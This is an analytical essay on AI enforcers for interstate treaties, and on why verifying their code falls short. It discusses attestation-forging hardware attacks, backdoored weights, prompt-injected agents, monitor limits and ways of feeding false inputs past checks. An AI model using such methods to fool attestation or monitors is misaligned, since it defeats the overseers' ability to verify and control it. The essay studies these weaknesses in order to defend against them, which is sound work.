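# Why proving an AI enforcer unmodified does not guarantee its commitments are kept

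## What is an AI enforcer, and why verify its software?

An AI enforcer is an artificial intelligence system that the parties to an agreement empower to detect breaches and impose the agreed consequence, even if one of them later objects. It is meant to produce a credible commitment, which is a promise or threat that others have good reason to expect will be carried out. The idea is still a proposal, and much of the discussion concerns rival states, which have no court above them to make them keep their word.

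Much of the appeal of an AI enforcer is that two governments can, at least in principle, confirm that it is running exactly the program they agreed on, whereas they can't confirm that a human arbitrator is as impartial as on the day they appointed her. Code verification means any check that a computer is running the agreed program, including a check of the AI model's weights, the learned numbers that determine how the model behaves. Such a check is useful, but an agreement can go unenforced even when the program is exactly the right one.

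### Why a deal that both sides want can fail

Schelling (1956), in *An Essay on Bargaining*, described how a negotiator can gain by giving up the freedom to choose. In one example, a buyer values a house at $20,000 but wants to pay only $16,000. Announcing that limit would not convince the seller, so the buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third party under which he forfeits $5,000 if he pays more. Any higher price would now leave him worse off than no sale, and a seller who can see the bet must take $16,000 or keep the house. But Schelling noted that the seller can offer the third party a modest sum to cancel the bet, so the commitment is only as firm as the third party's resistance to such offers. He also considered agents whose instructions are difficult or impossible to change, which comes close to what people now want from an AI enforcer.

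The buyer's bet is a way to pressure the other side. Promises also bind, and Schelling argued that an agreement needs one whenever it leaves anyone an incentive to cheat. Companies can make binding promises because they can be sued in court. Without that right to be sued, nobody would lend a company money or sign a contract with it.

States have nothing comparable. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, compared them to two gunslingers with no effective sheriff. Each would most like to shoot the other in the back, but both would rather live in peace than fight face to face. Neither can credibly promise not to shoot. Repeated dealings, which sustain many bargains, don't help here because the victim of a betrayal may not survive to retaliate.

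Fearon's model of preventive war shows how this can wreck a deal even when both sides understand each other perfectly. States A and B divide something of value each year. A proposes a division, and B can accept it or fight, with the winner taking everything from then on. Suppose the whole prize is worth 1 a year and both states value next year's share at nine-tenths of this year's, so that owning the prize for ever is worth 10. War costs each side 1, and today each would win with probability one half. War now is worth 4 to each state and an even split for ever is worth 5, so both prefer the split.

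But A is growing, and from next year it would win with probability 0.8. A war then would be worth only 1 to B, so A could demand nine-tenths of the prize and B would give in. Even if A hands over the entire prize this year, B gets 1 now and the equivalent of 0.9 from all later years, for a total of 1.9. Attacking now is worth 4, so B attacks. In general, B attacks when δp₂ − p₁ > c(1 − δ)², where p₁ and p₂ are A's chances of winning now and later, c is B's cost of war and δ is the discount factor (0.9 above). A credible promise by A not to exploit its future strength would prevent the war, but A has no way to make one.

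*War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell, 2006) found the same mechanism behind preventive wars, pre-emptive attacks and fights over assets that affect future bargaining power, such as the Golan Heights. In each case, a large, rapid shift in power breaks the bargain.

### The proposal to let AI enforce the bargain

People who expect AI to advance very quickly worry about this kind of shift. *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026), an essay from the research organisation Forethought, describes a scenario in which the United States and China are approaching an "intelligence explosion", a period of extremely fast AI progress. Each has an even chance of gaining a decisive advantage over the other. Each now controls 10 units of resources; the winner would end up with 10,000 and the loser with 1. If both care about the order of magnitude of what they hold (logarithmic utility),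 the gamble is worth only as much to each as a guaranteed 100 units. An equal split would give each 5,000, so both would gain enormously from a deal. But once either side becomes confident that it would win, it has a strong reason to defect, and neither sanctions nor a damaged reputation will stop it.

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2023), in *AGI and Lock-in*, had already suggested how AI might supply the missing promise. Groups with different values could agree on a compromise, jointly design AI systems whose goals embody it, and give those systems the means, including military means, to enforce it later. The suggestion is brief, and they label it speculative. Elsewhere, the paper gives reasons to trust such systems more than human officials. Human delegates always have other desires, such as status or survival, whereas designers might build an AI system to pursue a single goal, test it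 in large numbers of simulated crises and perhaps read its reasoning directly. All of this presupposes a way to control what advanced AI systems intend and do, known as the alignment problem, and the paper acknowledges that no solution exists yet.

Forethought's essay distinguishes two easily confused designs. One is a self-commitment device, which binds the state that builds it. A government might hand authority to AI systems that will retaliate for a breach even when retaliation no longer benefits the government, or install systems that will damage the government itself if it breaks the deal. The essay compares the retaliatory version with "Dead Hand", a mechanism for nuclear retaliation, though an AI version could answer a small breach with a small response. A state may say that its device will punish it for cheating, but its rival then has the difficult task of inspecting the device to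 find out whether that is true.

The other design is an enforcer that both sides build together, such as an impartial military force controlled by AI systems that exist to uphold the agreement. Historically, a world police force strong enough to be credible would have been the most valuable thing in the world to capture. The essay argues that the motivations of a jointly designed AI "could in principle be tamper-proof and easy to verify". Overall, it expresses uncertainty, with somewhat more hope than doubt, and acknowledges that decision-makers may find such machinery too strange and untested to rely on.

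That phrase combines two claims that need different evidence. "Tamper-proof" means that nobody has altered the system since the parties approved it, which code verification can check directly. Verifying motivations means knowing what the system will do in untested situations, and comparing two copies of a file cannot reveal that. Code verification provides evidence about motivations only insofar as the parties understood the system when they approved it.

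*Treaty-Following AI* proposes that each state's AI agents follow orders except where doing so would breach a designated treaty. Such an agent is milder than an enforcer because it refuses to take part in violations but does not punish them. Its owner still needs a way to convince other states that the agent is what the owner claims.

### Where automated enforcement fits among other ways to commit

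The enforcer is one of several commitment mechanisms that AI might make possible, and not obviously the best. Leskelä's *Commitment ability in multipolar AI scenarios* classifies these mechanisms. It covers commitments among advanced AI systems rather than governments, but most of the difficulties apply to both. Leskelä looked for mechanisms that could handle a wide range of contracts and work with more than one kind of AI architecture, without using up the gains from cooperation. None of the mechanisms she considered clearly meets all three criteria.

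Some ways for AI systems to trust each other's commitments rely on understanding the other party. The systems might adopt architectures so transparent that others could read their intentions, although current AI is opaque and seems likely to remain opaque for a while. They might pool resources to build a far more capable central arbitrator to judge whether each one's commitments are sincere. Its advantage might have to be vast, since biologists have mapped the 302 neurons of the worm *C. elegans* and still cannot explain most of what they do. Or trust might spread through a decentralised network, where A trusts B because they share components, B trusts C because they share a history, and A and C deal through B.

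Others change what the parties will do or want to do. Repeated interaction and the threat of punishment encourage honesty, but less reliably when the stakes keep rising, since a patient cheat can behave well until the prize is big enough. Strategic delegation gives the decision to an agent with different incentives, such as a manager whose job is to keep the firm in the market even at the expense of profits, and who will therefore fight off new entrants. This works only if the delegation is credible. Automated mechanisms are another option. These devices respond to events in a fixed way and are simple enough for outsiders to see how they work.

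An AI enforcer combines features of several of these, since it acts automatically, arbitrates, and serves as a delegate. An automatic device is credible because it is simple, but Leskelä doubted that anything so simple could represent most of the contracts worth having. She thought crude mechanisms were better suited to destructive threats than to complicated voluntary trades. An AI system might be able to interpret a complicated contract, but it would then be too complex to understand by inspection. Code verification partly addresses this problem, because two parties can confirm that they have the same program without either fully understanding it.

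Her other doubts about automated mechanisms concern failures that can happen without anyone changing the device's code. Even if a mechanism is sound, the intelligent party who installed it may be able to arrange its surroundings in a way that lets them defect. She raised a similar worry that a transparent AI system could open itself to inspection after changing something important elsewhere. Honest builders also face problems, because a rigid mechanism copes badly with unexpected events and choosing its triggers requires a good model of the world. Her example is nuclear warning, where unforeseen details such as weather anomalies have led to mistaken near-launches.

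### Two states, a limit on training and a bond

For example, two states, A and B, might agree that neither will carry out an AI training run above a certain size, say 10²⁶ operations. A training run is the computation that produces a model's weights, and counting its arithmetic operations is a common way to measure its size. Both governments fear what the resulting model could do, but capability is hard to observe from abroad. Schelling had pointed out that where nobody can observe compliance directly, the parties may have to bargain over something they can observe and set a somewhat arbitrary limit on it.

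Each state deposits a bond, a large sum that it forfeits if it exceeds the limit. The two governments design the enforcer together and install identical copies, one in each state, so that neither has to rely entirely on a machine in the other's hands. The copies read meters at the data centres that the states have declared, judge whether a breach has occurred and, if it has, transfer the offender's bond to the other side. (What should happen if the copies disagree is something the treaty would have to settle.)

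This jointly built enforcer imposes a much milder penalty than an army would. It has the same inspection problem as the self-commitment device, because one copy sits on the territory of the state it may have to punish. A could secretly replace its copy with a near-identical program that ignores the readings from one large data centre. If B could not detect the swap, it would have little reason to sign. Verifying that A's machine is running the agreed program, for example through a signed report from the machine's own hardware, would address that fear, which is a good reason to do it.

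Now suppose that nobody has altered the program, and A begins a run of 3 × 10²⁶ operations. B will receive the bond only if all of the following hold:

- Software: the copies are running the program that the two states agreed on.
- Inputs: the meters report the run truthfully, and the run takes place somewhere that has a meter.
- Infrastructure: the copies keep their electricity, network connections and stored records, although A controls the building that houses one of them.
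- Means of enforcement: the bond still exists and is worth having, and whoever keeps the account obeys the order to transfer it.
- Meaning of the rules: the words "training run" still cover what A is doing, even if A has divided the work into smaller pieces or adopted a method that the drafters never imagined.

Code verification by itself covers only one item on the list, the software. If A tampers with a meter, cuts a cable, empties the account or finds a gap in the definition, the program is unchanged and will still pass the check.

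Schelling observed that a loophole weakens a threat as soon as the threatened party can see it, which can be before any breach occurs. If A believes it could get around any one of the five requirements, the bond does little to deter A, however thoroughly B has checked the code. If B suspects that A believes this, B may refuse the deal.

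## What does proof of unaltered software establish?

In the treaty between A and B, one copy of the enforcer runs on a machine inside A's territory. B wants evidence that this machine is running the program both states approved, preferably without keeping inspectors there constantly. The usual technique is remote attestation, in which a machine's hardware signs a report about the software it has loaded. Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues set out the general architecture in *RFC 9334*, written for the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops technical standards for the internet. One of their examples is a bank whose computers are set to reject any system in an unknown state.

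### From source code to a signed report

The chain begins with source code, the text that programmers write. Experts from A and B can read it, but a processor can't run it until a program called a compiler translates it into a binary file of machine instructions. Ordinary compilation can produce different files from the same source, for instance because the compiler records the time or a folder name. A reproducible build removes these differences, so A and B can each compile the source on their own machines and get files that match bit for bit. Without a reproducible build, B could read all the source code and still not know whether the file on A's machine came from it.

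The model's weights need separate treatment because nobody writes them by hand or can read them the way a programmer reads source code. Repeating a large training run will not normally reproduce them exactly, so the two states would have to agree on one file of weights and each keep a copy.

Each state then computes a hash of the binary and the weights. A hash is a short fingerprint of a file, and altering any bit of the file changes the fingerprint. With SHA-256, a widely used method, the fingerprint is 256 bits long however large the file is. Someone trying to make a doctored program with the same fingerprint as the approved one would need around 2²⁵⁶ guesses. If A could prepare both programs in advance, it would need only about 2¹²⁸, which is still far more than any existing computer could make. The treaty can therefore identify many gigabytes of software by a single line of characters.

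Next, A loads the program into trusted hardware, a processor that isolates a program from the machine's owner. Engineers call the isolated area an enclave or a trusted execution environment. The hardware computes the hash itself as it loads the program. Birkholz and colleagues describe a layered version, in which code permanently stored in the machine hashes the program that starts the operating system, and that program hashes the core of the operating system before handing over control. The core can then hash the enforcer. B can detect an altered layer because the layer beneath it recorded its hash before it started. Nothing hashes the bottom layer, so B has to rely on the manufacturer's assurance about that layer.

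Whoever decides what the measurement covers can easily leave out something important. Sokolov (2026), in *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence*, notes that attesting to a particular model version requires measuring the model file as well, which not every deployment does. Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung (2026), in *AI Identity*, point out that an attacker can subvert an AI agent through its instructions, credentials or tools without altering the underlying model. For example, A might leave the code and weights intact but add one sentence to the model's standing instructions telling it to treat a certain data centre as exempt. The agreed hash therefore has to cover those instructions too.

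B now sends a nonce, an unpredictable number that it has not used before. The hardware puts the nonce and the stored hash into a report and signs it with a private key that should never leave the chip. A cannot pass off an old report as new, because the old report would not contain this nonce. A signed timestamp could also show that the report is new, but according to Birkholz and colleagues, many trusted execution environments can read only a clock outside their protection.

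Finally, B checks that the signature traces back to a key the manufacturer vouches for, that the nonce is the one it sent, and that the hash matches the one in the treaty. Birkholz and colleagues call A's machine the attester, the party that evaluates the report the verifier, and the party that acts on the evaluation the relying party. The manufacturer is an endorser, and whoever supplies the expected hash is a reference value provider. A company may hire someone else as the verifier, but B would do better to verify the report itself and derive the expected hash from its own build, because a corrupt verifier or a wrong reference value would make a doctored program look genuine.

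Sokolov ran a small version of this exchange on an emulated security chip. His verifier accepted the valid report, flagged a mismatch when he changed the fingerprint standing in for the model, and rejected an old report that he replayed in answer to a new challenge. It also rejected a forged account of the agent's actions that he attached to a valid report. The experiment shows that the checks work together, but not how well real hardware resists attack, because the chip was software.

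### What B can conclude

Suppose B sends its challenge at noon and receives a correct reply two seconds later. If the chip has kept its key secret, B can conclude that genuine hardware signed the report during those two seconds and had by then loaded a program with the agreed hash. The program may have been loaded months earlier. The nonce in the challenge shows when the report was signed, not when the program was measured, and Birkholz and colleagues warn that the values in a report can be much older than the signature on them.

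A more elaborate report can also cover what the program did. Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026) built a system that does this for AI agents that serve the public, described in *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*. An agent's developer may claim to use a guardrail, a program that screens the agent's actions and answers, but users ordinarily can't check this. In this system, the developer puts the guardrail inside a wrapper program f and loads f into an enclave, which records f's hash m. The wrapper then takes in the developer's private agent s, receives a user's message x and produces the response r = f(x, s). The signed report contains m and d = Hash(x, r). A user who has the public code of f, the message and the response can compute both values independently and compare them with the report. If both match, the agreed guardrail was in place when that message produced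 that response, even though the user never sees the agent.

In the treaty, x would be the meter readings and r the enforcer's order, so B could confirm that the agreed program had derived the order from those readings. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026) calls this property computational integrity. The readings themselves might still be false.

Jin and colleagues tested the scheme by altering the guardrail's code in ten trials, the signed report in a hundred, and the agent's response in another hundred. The check caught every change. Running inside the enclave slowed the system by about a third on average. A chatbot's users might notice that delay, but two governments could easily tolerate it. If the hardware is sound, a passed check is strong evidence against the secret swap that B feared.

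### Identity and behaviour

*Semantic Remote Attestation* (Haldar, Chandra and Franz, 2004) identified the central limitation of attestation. People who ask for it want to know how a program will behave, but they learn only which program is running. That program may have bugs or be malicious by design, so inferring its behaviour from its identity requires trusting whoever wrote or approved it.

The guardrail experiments by Jin and colleagues give some idea of how large the gap can be. One guardrail they used, Llama Guard 3, detected only 54% of the unsafe material in a set of test conversations, and 41% of what it flagged as unsafe was safe. Each of these mistakes could come with a valid proof. The guardrail's code also has to be public so that users can check it, which lets a dishonest developer study it and find ways past it. A financial news agent, for example, could give false advice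 while displaying proof that a guardrail had screened it. Jin and colleagues therefore warn against advertising the scheme as proof of safety.

An AI enforcer would have the same weakness. Before agreeing to obey it, A will want a full copy of its program and weights. With that copy, A could privately test thousands of descriptions of a forbidden training run until it found one that the enforcer classed as permitted. Keeping the weights secret would make this harder, but A would then be submitting to an enforcer it had never been able to examine.

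In the system that Jin and colleagues built, the AI models ran on outside services that the measured program contacted over the internet. The report established which services the program was written to call, but not which weights produced the answers, so users had to decide for themselves whether to trust those services. If an enforcer were designed this way, its code would be verified but the model making its judgments would not.

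Even complete certainty about a model's weights would not establish how the model will behave. Suppose a company tests a model it trained itself and finds that the model sometimes exceeds the authority its instructions give it. A hash comparison would still pass, because the behaviour comes from the weights the company trained, not from a later change to them.

Identical software doesn't guarantee identical decisions either. Otsuka and colleagues note that the same weights can produce different outputs from the same input, partly because these systems often choose among likely outputs at random. A's copy of the enforcer could therefore find a breach that B's copy does not, even if both are running exactly the agreed program. Sokolov explains that to make a decision repeatable, the parties would have to fix the sampling settings, the state of the random number generator, and the details of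 the arithmetic. The arithmetic matters because rounding makes results depend on the order in which processors add numbers. B could then rerun a decision that A's copy had made and check that it came out the same, but this would not show that the decision was right.

Haldar and colleagues proposed attesting to behaviour directly with a trusted virtual machine, software that runs other programs and can inspect them as they run. A remote party asks it to confirm some property, such as that a program can't open arbitrary network connections or that the program's input meets a certain condition. They built a prototype and used it in two applications, a peer-to-peer network and a distributed computing project. The virtual machine itself still needs ordinary attestation by hash.

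Their approach works because the code they studied retains much structure that other software can analyse. It might establish useful facts about the conventional code in an AI enforcer, such as that the code can never order a transfer larger than the bond. But the enforcer's decision about what counts as a training run would depend on its weights, which have no comparable structure.

### Between the check and the decision

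Security engineers distinguish the time of check from the time of use, because something can be sound when an inspector checks it and change before anyone relies on it. Birkholz and colleagues accept that this gap can't be eliminated, because a machine's state might change immediately after the machine reports it. A verifier can only decide how old a report it will accept.

Checking more often helps, but how much depends on how quickly A can cheat. Suppose A needs to run a doctored program for only ten minutes, long enough to process the readings that would reveal a breach, and B's challenges arrive at random about once a day. The chance that a challenge arrives during those ten minutes is 1 − e^(−10/1440), or about 0.7%. If B sends challenges every ten minutes on average, the chance rises to 1 − e^(−1), or about 63%. Both figures assume that A can't delay its reply until it has restored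 the real program.

A better remedy is to attach a report to every decision, as Jin and colleagues do with every response. Whoever holds the bond could then refuse any order that arrived without a report. Similarly, Birkholz and colleagues imagine power grids and other hazardous equipment that would accept commands only from systems that had passed attestation. But the report and the order must come from the same program. Otherwise, as Haldar and colleagues point out, a cheat could use the genuine program to pass the check and a different one for everything afterwards.

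This arrangement protects against false orders better than against missing ones. An enforcer that overlooks a breach issues no order, so B has nothing to verify. The treaty would have to require a signed verdict at fixed intervals, even when the verdict is that no breach has occurred.

Problems can also arise while the approved program is running without interruption. Its runtime state, the data it holds in memory and storage apart from its code, would include past readings, a record of earlier breaches and perhaps notes the model has written for later use. Ordinary attestation does not cover this state, as Haldar and colleagues observed. If a note falsely lists a data centre as exempt, the enforcer may apply the correct rules to false information. The host might also restore a state saved before a breach.

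One response is to monitor an AI agent's actions as it runs. *Attestation is All You Need* (Li, Niu and colleagues, 2026) describes AEGIS, a system designed to protect shared supercomputers from agents that an attacker has hijacked, for example by hiding instructions in a data file. A hijacked agent still has genuine credentials, so identity checks don't stop it. AEGIS gives each agent a signed profile of permitted behaviour, such as which files it may open, which network addresses it may contact and how much data it may send out. A monitor on each machine observes the agent's requests to the operating system and sends signed evidence to a central verifier. The system can slow the agent down, suspend it or shut it off, depending on how serious a violation is.

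In the developers' own tests, the declared limits alone detected 75% of attacks. Adding patterns from known attacks raised detection to 100% for attacks that leave recognisable patterns. The system raised no false alarms on the legitimate tasks in the tests.

That is promising for its intended setting but transfers only partly to a treaty. A monitor of this kind could catch an enforcer contacting an address that was not on its list. It would miss an enforcer that read the permitted meters, used the permitted tools and wrongly decided that a run was legal, because all of those actions are within the limits. Li and colleagues also assume that the defender administers the machines, but A administers the machines in its own data centre.

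### The tools behind the program

When A and B compile the same source and get the same binary, they may both have the same sabotaged binary. Ken Thompson explained how in his 1984 lecture *Reflections on Trusting Trust*. A compiler is itself a program, and programmers usually compile each new version with the previous one. Thompson described a compiler that inserts a backdoor when it compiles a computer's login program. When it compiles a new version of the compiler, it inserts the code for both tricks into that version. The saboteur can then delete the malicious code from the source, and each new version of the compiler will still contain it.

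Reading the source won't reveal this, and neither will comparing hashes if both states used the infected compiler. David A. Wheeler's solution, diverse double-compiling, uses a second, independent compiler. B uses it to compile the suspect compiler's source code. This produces a working compiler, but its binary will differ from the suspect's because a different tool produced it. B then compiles the same source with this new compiler. If the suspect compiler is uninfected, the final binary should match the suspect's bit for bit.

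The method requires repeatable compilation and a second compiler that does not contain the same sabotage. Two rival states are unusually well placed to meet the second requirement because each can supply a compiler that the other did not help make. Model weights are harder to check because there is no readable source to compare them with. If someone had trained the model to overlook breaches that carried a particular mark, both states would compute the same hash and approve the compromised file.

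For conventional code, programmers can go beyond testing and write a formal, computer-checked proof that it meets a mathematical specification. Such a proof is evidence about how the code will behave, but it holds only if its assumptions are true. In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, Pedro Fonseca and colleagues (2017) examined three formally verified systems for coordinating groups of computers and found 16 bugs, some of which crashed servers or returned wrong results. Most of the bugs came from false assumptions at points where the verified code interacted with something unverified.

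The pattern counts partly in favour of formal verification, since the errors were concentrated where verified code met unverified parts. But an AI enforcer would have many such interfaces, because its verified code would have to read messages from meters, consult the model and send orders to the keeper of the bond.

### When the report itself is false

B can rely on a signed report only if A cannot forge one. In 2025, researchers published three attacks on trusted hardware (Battering RAM, WireTap and TEE.fail), all of which require physical access to the machine.

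Keysight (2025), a maker of electronic test equipment, put the cost of Battering RAM at under $50 and that of WireTap at about $1,000. Both attacks affect SGX, Intel's enclave technology, on third-generation Xeon server processors. The Hacker News (2025) quoted WireTap's discoverers as saying that their attack mainly exposes secrets, whereas Battering RAM mainly undermines integrity, and that both SGX and SEV, AMD's equivalent, are easy to break by such means. The secrets they obtained included the keys that sign attestation reports. With those keys, an attacker can pose as genuine SGX hardware while running an unprotected program.

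Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026), in *TEE.fail*, showed that the problem extends to newer machines. Their equipment cost under $1,000, although earlier work had estimated around $170,000. They broke Intel's SGX and TDX, the second of which isolates whole virtual machines, and AMD's SEV-SNP. They obtained signing keys from an Intel machine whose official status was fully up to date, which let them sign any report they liked. They also passed Nvidia's attestation for graphics processors, the chips that run most large AI models, by presenting an attestation from a different computer while the work ran without protection.

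The chip makers did not dispute these findings. Intel's security announcement *TEE.fail* (2025) lists the fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon and the Xeon 6 as affected by the new attack and repeats that such physical attacks are out of scope. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) gives the same reason for planning no mitigations.

That position makes sense for a customer who rents computers in a guarded data centre and worries far more about hackers than about the operator. But Chuang and colleagues found that many users adopt trusted hardware so that they won't have to trust the operator, whom the makers rely on for physical security. One of their targets was BuilderNet, which processes millions of dollars a month as part of the Ethereum blockchain's infrastructure. They showed that a dishonest operator could extract BuilderNet's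 secrets and profit from them without detection.

The treaty is an extreme case of the same mismatch, because the operator is the state that the enforcer is meant to bind. A can keep the chip for years and take it apart in private, under military guard. A government could easily have paid $170,000 for the equipment, so the fall in price changes little for A. But the attacks show that the hardware is poorly protected against its owner, even when it is officially rated "up to date".

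Once A has a signing key, it can run a doctored enforcer on any computer and answer each of B's challenges with the right nonce and hash. Every check B makes will succeed. Sending more challenges won't help, because the report doesn't show whether A has stolen the key that signed it.

Someone other than the host might also have the key. Birkholz and colleagues note that manufacturers sometimes generate signing keys outside the chip and copy them in at the factory, and that anyone who intercepts a key there could later forge reports. Companies generally accept this risk from a reputable supplier, but rival states may not, especially if the supplier is subject to the laws of one of them. Sokolov acknowledges that hardware attestation still requires trust, now in the manufacturer's endorsements and supply chain.

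### Repairs and alternatives

WireTap's discoverers proposed several defences, including stronger memory encryption and extra protection for the signature inside each report, according to the news site SecurityWeek. These are mostly suggestions for future designs. Intel has indicated that it can't fix the memory encryption in its current processors through microcode, the low-level instructions that a manufacturer can update after sale. Chuang and colleagues therefore expect physical attacks to remain possible for the foreseeable future.

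Some blockchain projects have begun to check where a machine is as well as what it is running. They ask for evidence that the hardware is in a secure cloud facility, or accept reports only from a list of chips in places they consider safe. Birkholz and colleagues had already noted that an organisation may trust a device on its own premises and distrust an identical one elsewhere, because physical possession makes many attacks possible.

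In the treaty case, a list of approved chips would stop A from answering B's challenges with a key stolen from an unrelated computer, but A could still attack the approved chip in A's own building. A location check helps B only if A cannot work on the machine undisturbed at that location, which depends on who guards the site.

Verifiable computing does not rely on trusted hardware. Allen and colleagues describe it as a family of cryptographic techniques for proving that a computer carried out a computation correctly. Checking such a proof typically takes much less work than repeating the computation. A could not forge one by taking a chip apart, because the proof depends on mathematics and does not need a secret key inside the machine. Producing the proof is the demanding part, and Jin and colleagues call the overhead of one common type, zero-knowledge proofs, prohibitive compared with trusted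 hardware. A chatbot has to answer within seconds, but an enforcer that issued one verdict a day could perhaps wait for its proof. B would then no longer need to trust the chip maker to know that a verdict came from the agreed program, but would still need some other reason to believe the verdict was right.

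## Can an unaltered enforcer be deceived about the facts?

The enforcer in the treaty between A and B uses meter readings to infer whether a training run has taken place, because it does not directly observe runs. The readings arrive through a data feed, a channel that supplies a program with facts about the world (blockchain developers call it an oracle). If the readings are misleading, an unaltered program will reach the wrong verdict, and the hardware's signed report will correctly confirm that the agreed program reached it.

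A can mislead the enforcer in five broad ways. It can change the thing a meter measures, so that an accurate reading gives the wrong impression. It can alter the signal between the meter and the enforcer. It can do the forbidden work somewhere that has no meter, or openly disconnect the meters and leave the enforcer without data. Or it can supply accurate data and exploit how the AI model interprets them.

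B also has a motive to deceive the enforcer. If the enforcer finds a breach, B receives A's bond, so B would profit from readings that falsely showed a training run. The enforcer therefore has to guard against deception by both states, and a precaution against one can make deception easier for the other.

### Accurate readings of a manipulated quantity

In October 2022, Mango Markets, a blockchain lending platform, lost about $110 million while its software worked as written. Users could borrow cryptocurrency against collateral, which the platform valued automatically. According to DL News' *Prosecutors appeal acquittal of Mango Markets exploiter Avraham Eisenberg*, Eisenberg traded with himself to push up the price of MNGO, the platform's own token. He then borrowed against contracts whose value followed that price.

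Suppose a platform lends up to half the value of any collateral. Someone who holds $10 million of collateral and drives its price up twentyfold can borrow $100 million against it and never repay. The program's price is accurate, since trades took place at that price, but it no longer indicates what anyone else would pay.

Eisenberg called this a legal trading strategy. In 2024 a jury convicted him of commodities fraud, commodities market manipulation and wire fraud. In 2025 Judge Arun Subramanian vacated the two commodities convictions and acquitted him of wire fraud. On the wire fraud charge, he reasoned that the platform had measured the actual value of the collateral, so Eisenberg had not misrepresented anything. The platform also had no terms of service, and the judge found no evidence that its "borrow" function obliged anyone to repay. Prosecutors appealed, arguing in a December 2025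 brief that "borrow" plainly implies an intent to repay and that the platform's user guide had spelled out the borrower's duties.

Under the ruling, conduct that a platform's code permits can still be unlawful. WilmerHale's *Reversals of Fraud Charges Highlight Difficulties in Bringing Market Manipulation Cases* (2025) explains that the court judged the alleged manipulation of MNGO's price on other trading platforms by its effect on the wider market. But in 2026 another New York judge, Jessica Clarke, relied on the acquittal when she acquitted two brothers whom prosecutors had accused of exploiting Ethereum's software to obtain about $25 million. Steptoe's *SDNY Crypto-Fraud Acquittal Highlights Limits Of Wire Fraud Statute* (2026) reports her view that frustrating the "spirit" of a system is not in itself fraud.

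The treaty has a similar weak point because it limits operations, whereas a typical meter would measure something else, such as electricity. A could try to make a training run consume power in much the same pattern as ordinary services. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, expect it to be difficult to work out what chips are doing from their power consumption when a well-resourced state is trying to hide it. They suggest that temporary access to the code would help by supplying correctly labelled examples for comparison.

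If B discovered the disguise, A could argue, much as Eisenberg did, that every reading was accurate and that A had never promised the readings would mean anything in particular. The treaty should therefore prohibit manipulating what the meters measure as well as tampering with the meters, even though the drafters can't list every possible manipulation.

### False readings of a real quantity

The best-known case of a falsified signal is Stuxnet, malware that attacked Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz. The plant used thousands of centrifuges, fast-spinning machines that are easily damaged if the pressure of the gas inside them rises. *To Kill a Centrifuge* (Langner, 2013) reconstructs from the malware's code how its earliest known version raised that pressure without anyone noticing.

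Industrial controllers at the plant read pressure sensors and operated valves, and each controller handled up to 984 centrifuges. The malware sat between a controller's normal program and the signals going in and out. Under certain conditions, it recorded 21 seconds of normal readings and replayed them in a loop while it closed valves and let the pressure build. The operators' screens and any automatic alarms would have received the old readings. The normal program kept running, but on false inputs, and its commands no longer affected the valves.

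A check of that control program alone would have found nothing wrong. But the attackers had infected the controller it ran on, so a check of all the controller's software could have exposed them. In the treaty, attesting the enforcer's machine would not check a separate device that collects and forwards the meter readings. If A can alter that device, A can deceive the enforcer without changing anything B verifies.

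Langner also points out that only this early attack on pressure used the replay, although people often assume otherwise. A later version attacked the speed of the centrifuges and suspended the normal control program. Any monitoring software that took its data from the controller would have kept receiving the last speeds recorded before the attack, which looked right because the speed was supposed to be constant. An enforcer that treats a constant reading as a sign that nothing is wrong could be deceived in the same way by a meter that has stopped updating.

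The extent of Stuxnet's damage is less clear. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant* found that a major problem directly affected at least 11 cascades, or linked groups of centrifuges, between November 2009 and late January 2010. Langner cautions that nobody has established how many controllers the malware infected and that the plant's troubles could have had another cause. The code is good evidence that the replay was technically possible, but it is not good evidence of how many machines Stuxnet broke.

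### What a signature on the data proves

One defence is to give each meter a private key and have it sign every reading together with the time. The enforcer could then detect if A changed a reading in transit or presented last week's readings as today's.

The signature proves that someone with the key signed those exact numbers. It doesn't prove that the meter measured correctly, or that the meter was the one using the key. The later version of Stuxnet, for example, carried stolen digital certificates that let it pose as legitimate driver software on Windows computers.

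News photography has the same problem. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA) publishes a standard for attaching signed records of origin to images, and Canon (2026) describes its C2PA system as helping to preserve that information from the moment a photo is taken. Such a record can help an editor detect later changes to a picture, but it can't establish that the scene was genuine, because a camera could attach a valid signature to a photograph of a staged event.

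Nikon's version failed even at the narrower task. In August 2025, Nikon released new software for its Z6 III camera, including a C2PA service that it said "increases the credibility of images" (Nikon, 2025). About a week later, PetaPixel's *Nikon Z6 III's C2PA Functionality Has a Significant Security Vulnerability* (2025) reported that the camera could combine several images, including one taken without C2PA protection, and sign the result. The combined picture then passed authentication checks. According to heise online's *Nikon struggles with security problems in photo authentication*, the photographer Adam Horshack had found that the camera's multiple-exposure function made this possible.

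The camera was running its maker's official software and the signature was valid, but the software had let an image of unknown origin into the signing process. Nikon suspended the service, which it had labelled a beta version, and then confirmed that it would revoke every certificate issued up to that point, as Digital Camera World's *Nikon revokes all C2PA image authenticity certificates after major vulnerability exposed* reported. These included the certificates of photographers who had done nothing wrong.

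This clean-up would be harder under a treaty. If someone found a comparable flaw in the meters, B would have reason to doubt every reading the meters had ever signed, including those the enforcer had already used to reach a verdict. A could just as reasonably object to forfeiting its bond because of such readings. The treaty would need a rule for periods whose records can no longer be trusted, and independent records kept by inspectors would be valuable then.

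Signed reports of location have a similar limit. Scher and Thiergart discuss chips that could show roughly where they are by how quickly they answer servers around the world. Nothing travels faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so if a server receives a reply within two milliseconds of sending a request, whatever sent the reply must be within about 300 kilometres. But if A extracted the chip's key and put it in another machine near the server, that machine could send the reply and the chip itself could be anywhere.

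### Work that no meter covers

A could also train its model at an undeclared site, without tampering with any meters. The enforcer would receive accurate, properly signed readings from all the declared data centres and conclude that A was complying.

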